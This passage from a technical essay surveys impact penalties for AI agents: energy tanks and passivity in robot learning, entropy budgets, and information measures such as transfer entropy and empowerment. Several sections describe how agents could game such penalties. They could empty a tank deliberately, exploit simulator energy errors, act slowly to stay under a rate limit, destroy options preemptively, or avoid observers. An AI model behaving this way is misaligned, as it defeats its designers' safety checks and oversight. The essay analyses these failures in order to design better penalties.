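The meter should get the same figures by adding up force times velocity over the duration of the contact. Suppose the contact lasts a hundredth of a second with a constant force of 333 N. The box's average speed during the contact is 0.83 m/s, so the energy transferred is 333 × 0.83 × 0.01 = 2.78 J. But a simulator with one-millisecond steps that uses the box's velocity at the start of each step gets only 2.5 J, which is 10% too low. Multiplying the force by the distance the box moves during each step avoids this error.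 *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (Zanella, Palli and colleagues, 2023) does the same for a robot's motors. If the torque is constant during a step, torque times the change in joint angle gives the motor's work exactly, however long the step is.

Now describe the same collision from a frame that moves at the robot's initial velocity. In this frame the robot starts at rest, and the box comes towards it at 1 m/s with 1 J of kinetic energy. Afterwards the box moves away at 0.67 m/s with 0.44 J, and the robot has 0.56 J. The box has *lost* 0.56 J to the robot. In general, if the box gains energy E and momentum p in the floor's frame, then in a frame moving at velocity u it gains

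E′ = E − u · p.

| Velocity of the frame | Energy the box gains | Momentum the box gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the floor) | 2.78 J | 3.33 kg·m/s |
| 0.83 m/s (the common centre of mass) | 0 | 3.33 kg·m/s |
| 1 m/s (the robot before impact) | −0.56 J | 3.33 kg·m/s |

The momentum transfer is the same in all three frames, but the energy transfer changes size and sign. In *What's right and what's wrong with transference theories* (1995), Dowe listed the direction of transference as one of three difficulties for energy-transfer theories. His own definition of an interaction requires only an exchange, so he doesn't have to specify which object gave and which received. A penalty can't avoid the problem this way, because it needs an amount, and also a direction if it counts only what leaves the agent.

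The designer therefore has to fix a reference frame, and the floor of the room is the natural choice. A frame attached to the robot works for an arm bolted to a bench but not for one on wheels, because in that frame a robot that drives into a box receives energy from the box.

### Energy tanks

Once the frame is fixed, the running total can also serve as a budget. Robot engineers call such a budget an energy tank. It is a number in the control software that starts at a chosen level and falls as the robot does work. When it runs low, the software scales down the robot's commands.

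Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, combine a tank with a cap on power. At each step the learned policy requests a command u, and the software computes the power p that the command would deliver, as the absolute value of force times velocity. It then multiplies the command by a factor γ:

γ = min(1, P_max / p, E / (p Δt)).

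P_max is the power cap, E is the energy left in the tank, and Δt is the length of a step. The energy in the tank then falls to E − γpΔt. The table shows an example in which the tank starts with 0.45 J, the cap is 20 W, and each step lasts 0.01 seconds.

| Step | Power requested | Factor γ | Energy spent | Left in tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 W | 1 | 0.10 J | 0.35 J |
| 2 | 40 W | 0.5 | 0.20 J | 0.15 J |
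| 3 | 40 W | 0.375 | 0.15 J | 0 |
| 4 | 10 W | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In step 2 the power cap halves the command. In step 3 the tank holds too little energy even for the capped command, and after that the robot receives no command.

Tanks differ in how they treat energy that flows back into the robot. In the standard design, returning energy refills the tank. Zanella and colleagues' 2023 version ignores it, so the level can only fall. Huang and colleagues take the absolute value of the power, so returning energy drains their tank too. If an agent throws a ball with 2 J and catches it again, the tank loses nothing overall in the first design, 2 J in the second and 4 J in the third.

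Engineers introduced tanks to guarantee *passivity*. A passive system can't give out more energy than it has stored and taken in. Two passive systems remain passive when they touch, so a passive robot stays stable against any passive object, even one that its designers know nothing about. A controller can break passivity without any obvious fault. Many robot arms behave as if a spring pulled the hand towards its target. When stretched by 3 cm, this virtual spring stores 0.135 J at a stiffness of 300 N/m and 0.45 J at 1,000 N/m. If the software raises the stiffness from the lower value to the higher one while the spring is stretched, it adds 0.315 J that the system had neither stored nor taken in, and the robot can pass this energy on to whatever it is touching.

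### Learning with an energy budget

In 2023 experiments, Zanella and colleagues first added a tank to a policy that others had already trained to open doors with a simulated seven-joint arm. They ran the policy 100 times without a tank and set the energy budget to the most energy used in any run. When an outside force disturbed the arm, the policy kept using energy if it had no tank, while the tank cut off the supply once the budget was used up. An empty tank was also a sign that the task was not going as usual.

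They then trained a simulated pendulum to swing up and balance, with and without a tank. Both versions reached about the same reward, but the one with a tank learned more slowly. The one without a tank sometimes spent almost 50 times as much energy during training. The version with a tank also learned to do the task with less energy.

The experiment exposed a problem with using a budget during training. The tank's level depends on everything the agent has done so far, so the current positions and velocities no longer determine what happens next, and standard learning algorithms are designed for cases where they do. The designer can show the agent the tank's level or end the episode when the tank is empty. Zanella and colleagues ended the episode, and they point out that rewards must then be non-negative. Otherwise the agent may learn to empty the tank on purpose to stop losing points. An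 impact penalty can easily make rewards negative, so the warning applies there too.

Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, trained a robot arm to find its way through a maze by touch. Every version limited force to 40 N. Some also limited total energy, and some of these limited the rate of energy flow as well. Breaking any limit ended the episode. They compared the energy-limited policies with one trained under the force limit alone. Each policy was tested under the limits it had trained with, over 100 episodes for each of three training runs.

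| Limits in training, besides force | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 8 J budget | 99.3% |
| 4 J budget | 91.3% |
| 8 J budget and 0.7 W flow limit | 62% |

Training runs varied widely around the 62%, with a standard deviation of 40 points. Zhang and colleagues say that training under a flow limit went poorly because the agent was too cautious, unable to change its stiffness quickly enough to explore the maze.

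Under common limits of 6 J and 0.5 W, the policy trained without energy limits, which has the perfect score in the first row, consistently broke the flow limit. Filtering its commands removed the energy violations, but it still used up its energy budget faster than the other policies. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the filter out of training, because a filter that corrects a bad action before it takes effect leaves the agent with no evidence that the action was bad. On a real arm, the policies trained with energy limits each succeeded in all three trials, while the one trained without them failed one of three by pushing too hard at a turn. Three trials per policy are too few to establish much.

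Huang and colleagues combine their tank with a reward that also penalises excessive force or energy use, which makes their system the closest of these to an impact penalty. In one version the policy plans a smooth path, and in another it chooses a new velocity at every step. They tested both versions with tanks on a real arm, which had to slide a tool through a maze that neither version had trained on. The path-planning version succeeded 89% of the time, against 60% for the other, with lower peak forces (8.5 N against 11.2 N). Because both versions had tanks, these figures show the benefit of planning a smooth path but don't measure the benefit of the tank. In simulated box pushing, where they also tested versions without a tank, the path planner with a tank kept peak power lowest.

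Even so, the better version exceeded its power cap 2.3% of the time on the real robot, probably because the software scales commands according to the force it is about to request, while the sensor measures the actual force. The two can differ sharply when a tool hits a wall.

*PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026) applies an energy tank to a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot commands. The network only proposes how stiff, damped and heavy the arm should feel, and the software deducts energy from the tank when stiffness or virtual mass increases. In 1,000 trials with deliberately bad proposals, none violated the passivity condition after the software corrected the proposals, compared with 50.5% without the correction.

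Zanella, Roozing and Califano (2026), in *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation*, limit only the part of the arm's kinetic energy that is directed towards an expected contact, such as a person's hand:

K = ½ m max(v, 0)².

Here v is the speed towards the hand, and m is the mass with which the arm would hit it, which depends on the arm's posture. Motion sideways or away from the hand does not count towards the limit. In a reaching task with a limit of 0.05 J, the arm reached 0.56 m/s, compared with 0.14 m/s when the same limit applied to all of its kinetic energy and 0.61 m/s with no limit. The tests used a conventional controller, but the method needs only the controller's commands, so it could also supervise a learned policy.

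For an impact penalty, this means penalizing only transfers in one direction, which helps only if the designer knows where the person is. When the direction is unknown, Zanella and colleagues recommend limiting the total transferred.

### What these budgets protect

Passivity protects the stability of the robot's contact with its surroundings, but does not by itself protect the people and objects there. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of safety limits for robots that touch people, call the idea that passivity equals safety a misconception. A robot whose tank has a very large energy budget still counts as passive, and it can release that energy in one blow. In Cao and colleagues' simulated connector insertion, the system had no passivity violations, but only 95.3% of trials stayed within all the safety limits, which also cover force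 and torque.

Contact safety needs limits that depend on the human body. The current international standard for industrial robot installations is ISO 10218-2:2025. ISO (2025) lists it as a complement to ISO/TS 15066, the specification for robots that work alongside people. According to the review, the new standard keeps the older specification's limits on contact force and pressure for each region of the body. These limits are partly based on a study that measured pain thresholds at 29 places on the body in 100 healthy adults. For contacts shorter than half a second, the limits are at least twice as high.

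The review shows how to convert a force limit into an energy limit. It treats the skin and flesh as a spring of stiffness k, which stores F²/2k when the force reaches F. The energy available to compress the spring depends on the effective masses of the robot and the body part, m_R and m_H, and on the speed v at which they approach each other:

½ · m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H) · v² ≤ F² / 2k.

Suppose a forearm tolerates 150 N and has a stiffness of 50,000 N/m. The right-hand side is then 0.225 J. If the robot's effective mass is 4 kg and the forearm's is 2 kg, the specification's value, the robot may approach at up to 0.58 m/s. If the forearm is pinned against a wall and can't recoil, the limit falls to 0.34 m/s.

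The left-hand side depends only on the speed of approach, so it is the same in every frame. For the 10 kg robot and the 2 kg box, it is 0.83 J in all three frames of the table. A designer who cares mainly about impact damage could therefore use it instead of the energy transferred. But it is close to zero for a gripper that gently picks up a vase and later lets it fall.

Even for injuries, joules are an imperfect measure. Zanella and colleagues note in the review that the same energy causes sharp pain from a needle and little or none from a foam ball. A limit on the energy of approach also doesn't stop a robot from continuing to press. The directional limit reduced the peak force of an impact from 13.4 N to 10.3 N, but a steady force of about 9 N remained with or without it.

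Low impact is a much broader aim than stability or contact safety. A robot with a 4 J budget can knock two vases off a table at 2 J each and stay within that budget, because a tank doesn't record what the energy was used for. None of the reinforcement-learning studies above reports damage to objects unrelated to the task.

A tank can cause damage when it runs empty. In the basic design, the motors then receive zero torque, so an arm holding a pot of soup drops it. Zhang and colleagues' filter avoids this by freezing the arm's stiffness at its last value.

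### Triggers

An agent opens a valve with 5 J of work, about as much as it takes to lift a litre of water half a metre. Behind the valve are 10,000 kg of water, which fall 10 metres and release

10,000 × 9.81 × 10 = 981,000 J.

A meter at the agent boundary records only the 5 J, and so does an energy tank.

The alternative is to penalize the agent for the energy released. The software would follow the contacts outward from the agent, from hand to valve to water, and add up how much stored energy each object it reaches loses within some period. The penalty is 981,000 J for the water, and 49 J instead of 0.01 J for the latch in the trigger test case. A simulator can compute the energy stored in height and in springs from positions alone, but it can count the energy in batteries and fuel only if someone has modelled them.

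This charge also penalises many harmless actions. Running a 2,000 W kettle for three minutes releases 360,000 J, more than a third as much as the flood. The floodwater releases the same energy whether it falls on an empty field or a house.

A designer might combine the charges and count each released joule as a thousandth of a supplied one. The flood then scores 986 and the kettle 360, but the latch that smashes the vase scores only 0.06, against 2 for knocking the vase over directly. If released joules count in full, the latch scores 49 and the kettle 360,000. No single weight gives the latch a substantial penalty and the kettle a small one, so the designer has to exempt kettles by name or give separate weights to different stores of energy.

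Some triggers release nothing. For example, a button that cuts the power to a million houses reduces the energy released in them, so neither charge covers it.

### An entropy budget

Stephen Fowler proposes a related limit in *Entropy production partially solves the Strawberry Problem*. The problem comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and asks how to get a very capable AI to make two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level without doing anything disruptive along the way. Fowler suggests limiting entropy production, which measures how fast energy is spreading out into less usable forms. When an amount of heat Q passes into surroundings at absolute temperature T, entropy rises by Q/T. The limit compares the rate σ at which a local region produces entropy with the rate predicted if the AI did nothing:

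|σ(acting) − σ(not acting)| ≤ δ.

Fowler conjectures that useful work needs a much smaller budget than an existential disaster would, so that some value of δ allows useful work while ruling out such a disaster.

The limit covers the open valve because the water's energy ends up as heat. If the water takes 100 seconds to fall and the room is at 293 kelvin, it produces about 33 joules per kelvin (J/K) of entropy every second, while the kettle produces about 7. Setting δ to 10 J/K per second therefore lets the agent boil water but prevents it from causing the flood. The limit also works without a list of energy stores drawn up in advance.

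However, the limit applies to a rate, so an agent can avoid it by working slowly. If it opens the valve only slightly and the water takes 1,000 seconds to drain, the rate drops to about 3. The limit also covers only the local region, so entropy produced beyond its edge doesn't count.

A more serious problem is that entropy is a poor measure of what matters to people. A resting person gives off roughly 100 watts of heat, or about 0.3 J/K of entropy per second, so a death changes the rate by about as much as switching off a 100-watt lamp. A budget that lets the agent use a kettle would therefore also let it kill up to twenty people, if it did so without producing much heat. Fowler proposes the limit as a guard against very large disasters, for use alongside other parts of a goal, and it suits that purpose better than it suits a household robot.

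Comparing the agent's action with doing nothing partly brings back the problem of preempted backups. The limit applies to each second separately, so an agent that causes a flood one minute before it would have happened anyway still exceeds the limit during that minute. But if a timer would have opened the same valve at the same moment, the two rates are equal and the agent is not penalised.

A commenter on the proposal objected that chaos is the main difficulty for any measure that relies on a counterfactual, since small actions eventually change everything. Fowler replied that the AI needs only a reasonable estimate of the entropy that would have been produced, not an exact prediction. This seems right in many cases. For example, the heat a room gives off is far easier to predict than the paths of its air molecules. Fowler conceded that someone could construct an environment in which the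 estimate is arbitrarily bad, but argued that every safety proposal has this weakness.

Fowler suggests a second use that needs no counterfactual. An agent that searches through many possible plans must produce some entropy as it computes, so monitoring its hardware puts an upper limit on how much it can have searched. The limit appears to hold for any kind of computer, but it is many orders of magnitude above what present computers achieve, so it hardly restricts them.

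### Simulators that create energy

Every calculation so far assumes that energy is conserved, but simulators often don't conserve it. For example, the simplest way to simulate a weight of mass m = 1 kg bouncing on a spring of stiffness k = 100 N/m is the explicit Euler method, which uses the current velocity to update the weight's position and the current force to update its velocity. Each step of length Δt then multiplies the energy by 1 + kΔt²/m. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the factor is 1.01, and after one second the weight has 2.7 times its initial energy. Steps of 0.001 seconds reduce the gain to about 10%. Other methods keep the error within bounds, and some lose energy instead.

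Contacts can add energy too. If two objects overlap at the end of a step, many simulators push them apart, and a strong correction can send a light object flying. A learning agent may exploit this, for example by pressing a box into a wall until the box shoots across the room. If the simulator corrects the overlap by moving the box directly, without a contact force from the robot, the meter records only the energy of the press.

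Choi's test for conservation is useful here as an audit. At every step, the software compares each object's energy gain with the work done on it by all recorded forces. In the collision above, the meter records a transfer of 2.78 J to the box. If the box leaves at 1.8 m/s, it has 3.24 J, so 0.46 J is unaccounted for. The designer can shorten the time step, discard episodes in which the mismatch is large, or add the mismatch to the agent's penalty whenever the agent is touching the object. The last option at least removes the agent's incentive to exploit the fault.

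Even if a simulator passes this audit, an agent trained in it can use a different amount of energy in reality. Zhang and colleagues found that their policies ranked in roughly the same order by energy use on the real arm as in simulation, with the one trained without energy limits using the most and the one trained on a 4 J budget using the least. But the rates of energy use differed from those in simulation, which they attribute to modelling errors and real friction. Designers who tune a penalty weight in simulation therefore need to check it on the robot.

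Many of the environments in which researchers test impact penalties have no simulated energy or momentum to measure. A grid world has no masses or forces. A computer's processor does use energy, but it uses about as much to read a small file as to delete it.

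## Measuring the information that passes from actions to the environment

Reading a file and deleting it leave the disk in different states, so someone who inspects the disk afterwards can often work out which command the agent sent. Information theory measures how much the inspection reveals, without using masses or forces. Collier's theory required a particular piece of information to survive from cause to effect. The measures that researchers apply to agents compare only amounts of information, as Wheeler recommended, and different measures can score the same act very differently.

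### Four measures

The entropy of a variable is the uncertainty about its value, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 1% of the time has 0.08 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. The mutual information between two variables is the amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), is the same reduction for someone who already knows Z.

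Mutual information has no direction. A robot that closes the windows whenever it rains shares information with the weather without affecting it. *Directed Information* (2026) splits the information shared by two series into a part that runs from the first to the second and a part that runs back. If the first series is the agent's actions and the second is the environment, the part that runs back is the environment's influence on the agent. This part also equals the average gap between observing the actions and setting them by intervention.

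*Transfer entropy*, which Thomas Schreiber proposed in 2000, adds a direction by using time. For an agent's actions A and an object with state X, it is

T = I(Aₜ; Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ, Xₜ₋₁, …, Xₜ₋ₖ₊₁).

Transfer entropy measures how much an action helps to predict an object's next state when the object's last k states are already known. It uses only observed frequencies.

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, replaced some of the observing with intervening. Their *information flow* from A to B, with other variables S held at imposed values, is

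I(A → B | Ŝ) = Σ p(s) p(a | ŝ) p(b | â, ŝ) log₂ [ p(b | â, ŝ) / Σ p(a′ | ŝ) p(b | â′, ŝ) ].

A hat marks a value that an experimenter sets, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the actions a′ the agent might have taken. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) interprets the flow as the total effect of A on B when no variables are imposed. Imposing the variables between A and B leaves only the direct effect.

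In an example adapted from Ay and Polani, intervention distinguishes causal influence from correlation. Two robots follow the same coin toss and move left or right together. A cable connects only robot 1 to a gate, which copies its position. Robot 2's position predicts the gate's perfectly, so their mutual information is 1 bit, although robot 2 has no effect on the gate. Once robot 2's position is known, robot 1's position gives no further information about the gate, so the conditional mutual information between robot 1 and the gate is 0. But if an experimenter sets robot 2's position directly, robot 1 still determines the gate's position. The information flow to the gate is therefore 1 bit from robot 1 and 0 from robot 2.

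Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, defined a measure for one object at a time. Their *causal action influence* on object j in state s is

Cʲ(s) = I(S′ⱼ; A | S = s),

where S′ⱼ is the object's next state. It conditions on the full current state, and it takes A to be an action chosen uniformly at random instead of by the agent.

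*Empowerment* is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what its sensors register later, as *Empowerment* (2013) explains. Over a horizon of n steps it is

Eₙ(s) = max I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁; Sₜ₊ₙ | Sₜ = s),

where the maximum runs over all ways of choosing the n actions. If the world is deterministic, it reduces to log₂ of the number of states the agent can reach and tell apart.

| Measure | What it conditions on | How the actions are distributed |
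|---|---|---|
| Transfer entropy | The object's observed past | As the agent acts |
| Information flow | Other variables, at imposed values | As the agent acts |
| Causal action influence | The full current state | Uniformly at random |
| Empowerment | The current state | In whatever way gives the most information |

### Why the agent's own policy hides its effects

The last column of the table matters most for a penalty. An outcome can't reveal more about an action than there was to learn about it:

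I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s) ≤ H(A | s).

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses this bound to choose which words an assistant can supply for a person. If a model can predict the next words the person would type, typing them gives the person little influence over the result. In a penalty, however, the same bound means that predictable damage goes unpenalized. Suppose a button smashes one vase each time the agent presses it, each press earns 1 point, and λ is 2 points per bit.

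| Share of steps with a press | Information per step | Average reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | −0.15 |
| 50% | 1 bit | −1.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

The agent does best to press the button at every step, because the penalty discourages only unpredictable behavior. Agents usually act at random early in training and settle into habits later, so the penalty would also shrink during training, even if the agent was settling into a destructive habit.

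Setting variables by intervention doesn't solve this, because Ay and Polani's formula still weights the actions by p(a | ŝ), the agent's own probabilities. If the agent always does the same thing in state s, the numerator and denominator are equal and the logarithm is zero. In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) describe the same failure for a variable that copies another, because fixing the original also fixes the copy, and no information is left to flow from the copy. Their own measure cuts the connection from cause to effect and feeds the effect random draws from the cause's overall distribution. Under this measure, an agent that presses the button whenever a lamp is red scores 1 bit per step if the lamp is red half the time, although its policy is deterministic. An agent that presses the button in every state still scores zero.

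Seitzer and colleagues use uniformly random actions in the calculation so that the agent's habits don't affect it. They prove that any policy that gives every action some chance leads to the same yes-or-no answer about whether the agent can influence the object. But the resulting number measures what the agent *could* do from its current state. In the example, the agent scores 1 bit at every step it spends beside the button, whether or not it presses. Janzing and colleagues draw a similar distinction, saying that mutual information quantifies factual influence and channel capacity quantifies potential influence.

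The score also depends on the list of available actions. If the agent has 100 actions and only one of them presses the button, a random choice presses it 1% of the time, and the score is 0.08 bits again. Adding 98 harmless gestures to a robot's original two actions would therefore cut its penalty for standing beside the button by more than nine-tenths. Empowerment avoids this because it uses the action distribution that gives the most information, under which the agent presses the button half the time and the score is 1 bit. Causal action influence is a lower bound on one-step empowerment, and Seitzer and colleagues prefer it partly because it is easier to compute.

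### Prediction and causal effect

Transfer entropy can be zero even when one variable fully controls another. Ay and Polani describe two cells that always hold opposite values and swap them at every step. In one version each cell copies the other, and in another each cell inverts itself. Both versions produce the same observed sequences, and the transfer entropy is zero in both because each cell's past already predicts its future. Ay and Polani report an information flow of 1 bit when the cells copy each other and 0 when they invert themselves.

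Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, compared the two measures in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. All the cells update together, each according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. Under the rule they used, a repeating pattern fills most of the row, and disturbances called gliders travel across it. They applied both measures from each cell to its right-hand neighbour over one step.

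| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Transfer entropy, conditioning on 16 past states | 0.080 bits |
| The same, also conditioning on the cell's other neighbour | 0.193 bits |
| Information flow | 0.523 bits |

In the repeating background, transfer entropy was almost zero. It rose at the gliders, reaching almost 8 bits at single points. Information flow was as high in the background as anywhere, including at the gliders, because changing a background cell would have changed its neighbour. Lizier and Prokopenko conclude that both measures are correct but quantify different things.

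Transfer entropy can miss the effects of regular, repeated actions, which is a worrying flaw in an impact penalty. Suppose a robot tips waste into a river every Monday. After enough weeks, the next spill can be predicted from the river's own history, so the transfer entropy from robot to river falls towards zero while the pollution continues. A shorter history reduces this problem. When Lizier and Prokopenko conditioned on only one past state of a cell in a cellular automaton and on its other neighbour, transfer entropy rose to 0.521 bits, almost the same as the information flow. They recommend this version to anyone who can't intervene in the system, but it fails when crucial combinations never occur in the data, and an impact penalty often concerns such rare events. For example, if no short circuit happens near flammable material without some other source of fire, transfer entropy can't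 link short circuits to fires.

Conditioning causes a separate difficulty when two causes work together. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016), in *Information Flows?*, use the exclusive-or, an operation that gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. A lamp with a push-button works this way. Pressing the button reverses the lamp, so its new state is the exclusive-or of its old state and the press:

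Yₜ = Xₜ₋₁ ⊕ Yₜ₋₁.

Suppose the agent presses the button at random half the time. Neither the agent's choice nor the lamp's old state alone gives any information about whether the lamp is now on, but together they determine it. Transfer entropy conditions on the lamp's past, so it attributes the whole bit of information to the button. James and colleagues object that the bit comes from both sources jointly, not from either alone.

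In their other example, the output depends on two outside series, like a stairway lamp controlled by a switch at each end of the stairs. If an agent sets one switch at random and a person sets the other, the transfer entropy from each switch to the lamp is zero. Also conditioning on the other switch gives 1 bit for each, or 2 bits in total, though the lamp can hold only 1. They explain both results by dividing information into four parts: the part unique to each source, the part the two provide redundantly, and the part they provide only in combination. Conditioning on one source removes the redundant part but adds the combined part.

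Of the two figures, a penalty should use the one that assigns the agent and the person 1 bit each for the same lamp. Counting the bit twice is a fault in an account of where information comes from, but it does little harm in a penalty, since either of them could have left the lamp alone. A score of zero is much worse, because it can miss real damage. Suppose an agent flips every bit in an encrypted file. Without the old contents, a meter finds the file equally random before and after, so it measures no information passing from the action to the file, although the file is ruined. Conditioning on the old contents restores the missing bit. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, October 2026) gives the general case, in which fair random noise combines with the action by exclusive-or. The measured information is then zero,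 even though a different action would have changed the outcome every time under the same noise. Testing this directly requires replaying the same noise, which is possible in a simulator but not in the physical world.

### Detecting control of an object

Seitzer and colleagues estimate their measure with a neural network that learns to predict the object's next position from the current state and an action. They draw 64 random actions, predict a distribution for each, and calculate how far each distribution is from the average of all 64. If the object would end up in the same place whatever the arm did, the distributions are identical and the score is zero.

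They tested whether a threshold on this score could identify when an agent has control of an object. In one environment, a simple one-dimensional task, the agent slides an object by colliding with it. In the other, a simulated arm picks up an object and places it elsewhere. The table gives the average precision, which is 1 for a perfect detector.

| Method | Sliding task | Pick-and-place task |
|---|---|---|
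| Causal action influence | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Simulator's record of contacts | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Entropy of the object's next position | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Attention weights of a Transformer model | 0.13 | 0.44 |

These are strong results, but the test treats potential influence as the correct answer. In the pick-and-place task, Seitzer and colleagues defined true control by how far the arm *could* move in one step. When the hand is close enough to touch the object but moves away, a record of contacts shows no contact. The test marks that as a mistake, although a designer who wants to penalise production would want that result.

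Seitzer and colleagues designed causal action influence to be maximised. With it as the only reward, the arm learned within 2,000 episodes to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air. When they added it to the task reward as a bonus, the arm reached a 60% success rate four times faster. They also used it to choose which past episodes to learn from, and this worked at least as well as ranking episodes by the energy passing from the arm to the object, which requires privileged knowledge of the physics. Information was therefore a good substitute for energy, at least for this purpose. Used as a penalty, the measure would teach the arm to stay out of reach of anything it could move. That would include the object it needs for its task, unless the designer gave that object a weight of zero.

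Work on empowerment mostly points the same way. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) trains agents to seek states where they have many options. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses empowerment to evaluate agents without setting them goals, and warns that optimising for empowerment can encourage unsafe exploration and gaming of the metric.

Several of the measure's requirements would also limit it as a penalty. Seitzer and colleagues assume that the agent observes the full state and that someone has already divided the world into objects. They found that neural networks sometimes fail to learn how actions affect objects, and an influence that the model hasn't learned incurs no penalty. The measure also covers only a single step. When an arm presses the latch in the trigger test case, the vase's next state doesn't depend on the action because the weight has yet to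 fall, so the latch gets a positive score and the vase gets zero. Seitzer and colleagues leave tracing influence from one object to another for future work.

### The button, the scribe and the vase

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing empowerment to keep an agent out of positions where it could easily do damage. For instance, a cleaning robot shouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it doesn't plan to use the water there. Potential influence is the right thing to measure for that purpose. Amodei and colleagues also gave three cases in which the penalty goes wrong.

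An agent that can either press or not press a button that cuts the power to a million houses has two options, so its empowerment is at most 1 bit. The limit is the same for a button that turns on a desk lamp. Amodei and colleagues explain that empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its environment, not how large its effects are.

The limit applies to more than empowerment. In LuValle and colleagues' study, a coin toss determines whether one cell of a cellular automaton is flipped. Each later cell that changes as a result carries 1 bit about the toss, but together they still carry only 1 bit, because it is the same bit in every cell. LuValle and colleagues therefore calculate the share of reachable cells and times at which the flip makes a difference. They call this information-exposure density and stress that it is not a flow of anything conserved. A designer could similarly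 measure the information reaching each house separately and add up the results, which would give the power cut a score of a million bits.

The sum reintroduces problems from the general formula for C. Someone has to decide what counts as a separate object, since a million houses could also be counted as one power grid. The score also depends on where the agent's boundary is drawn. In one of LuValle and colleagues' automata, widening the region they treated as the agent from 6 cells to 20 changed net inward influence to net outward influence. Widening the region also changed which cells followed which rule, so the boundary may not be the only reason.

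In the second case, a bystander writes down everything the agent does. The notebook identifies every action, so the agent's empowerment is at its maximum, although its impact may be trivial. An agent with 16 actions scores 4 bits per step, four times the score for the power cut. The penalty would give the agent a reason to avoid being watched, which is the opposite of what a safety team wants. Measuring each object separately helps too, because the designer can give notebooks and activity logs a weight of zero.

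In the third case, the agent breaks a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. Suppose the vase stays within reach for 100 steps and the penalty is 1 point per bit. While the vase is whole, the agent can leave it or break it, so it loses 1 point per step, or 100 points if it never breaks the vase. If it breaks the vase on the first step, it loses only 1 point in total. Causal action influence gives the same incentive, because the agent can do nothing more to the vase once it is in pieces. Scoring each object separately doesn't help, because the penalty would still apply to having the option instead of using it.

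Measuring empowerment also requires choosing a horizon, and Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, object that the choice is arbitrary. In one environment they give, a state's empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it never converges as the horizon grows. A simple example is a hub with four rooms around it, where the agent must return to the hub after each visit to a room. The hub's empowerment is 2 bits for an odd number of steps, because the agent can end in any of the four rooms, and 0 for an even number, because it must be back at the hub.

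Long horizons also cause saturation. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) notes that an agent with enough time may be able to reach almost any state from any other, which makes empowerment the same everywhere. To avoid this, it sums empowerment over many horizons, giving longer ones less weight, so the designer chooses a discount factor rather than a horizon. Too little noise has a similar effect. According to *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012), if the noise is small compared with the differences between outcomes, every outcome counts as distinct and empowerment is always close to its maximum. A measure that distinguishes positions of a vase a thousandth of a millimetre apart will thus give almost any agent in the room a high score. The designer has to choose a coarser resolution, and that choice in effect determines which changes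 matter.

Turner and colleagues propose an alternative called POWER, the average reward an agent could obtain over many possible reward functions. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) objects that POWER depends on the choice of reward functions and doesn't distinguish control from luck, since a state scores highly if it brings reward whatever the agent does. It finds empowerment better on both counts. But empowerment doesn't depend on any reward function, so a loss of empowerment doesn't measure how much a person has lost by their own standards.

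LuValle and colleagues show the same gap between information and value with two simple controllers. Each senses a random challenge of 0 or 1, passes it through an internal memory and acts on the result. One controller is designed to match the challenge and the other to do the opposite. With error rates of 10% in the sensor, 5% in the memory and 10% in the actuator, both pass 0.53 bits from action to outcome, but the first succeeds 78.8% of the time and the second 21.2%. A penalty based on these information scores alone would be the same for both controllers.

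Their study also proves that a competent controller must pass information from its actions to outcomes. If the challenges are unpredictable, no fixed response works for all of them, and the action is the only route to the outcome, then a controller with error rate ε must pass at least 1 − h(ε) bits per challenge, where h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. For an error rate of 1%, the minimum is 0.92 bits. Penalizing all information therefore penalizes the agent for doing its job well, and a high enough λ will make it stop responding to anything. The designer has to exempt the outcomes that belong to the task.

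### What actually happened

All four measures average over actions the agent might take, whereas production concerns the action it took. Seitzer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can identify whether the agent has influence in a state, but not which individual actions are causes. On their definition, an arm that moves away from a nearby object still counts as a cause of the object's position, because a different movement would have moved the object.

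Each average consists of terms for particular actions and outcomes, though, and a penalty could use those terms instead. Lizier and Prokopenko call such terms local values. Their local information flow is

f(a → b | ŝ) = log₂ [ p(b | â, ŝ) / Σ p(a′ | ŝ) p(b | â′, ŝ) ],

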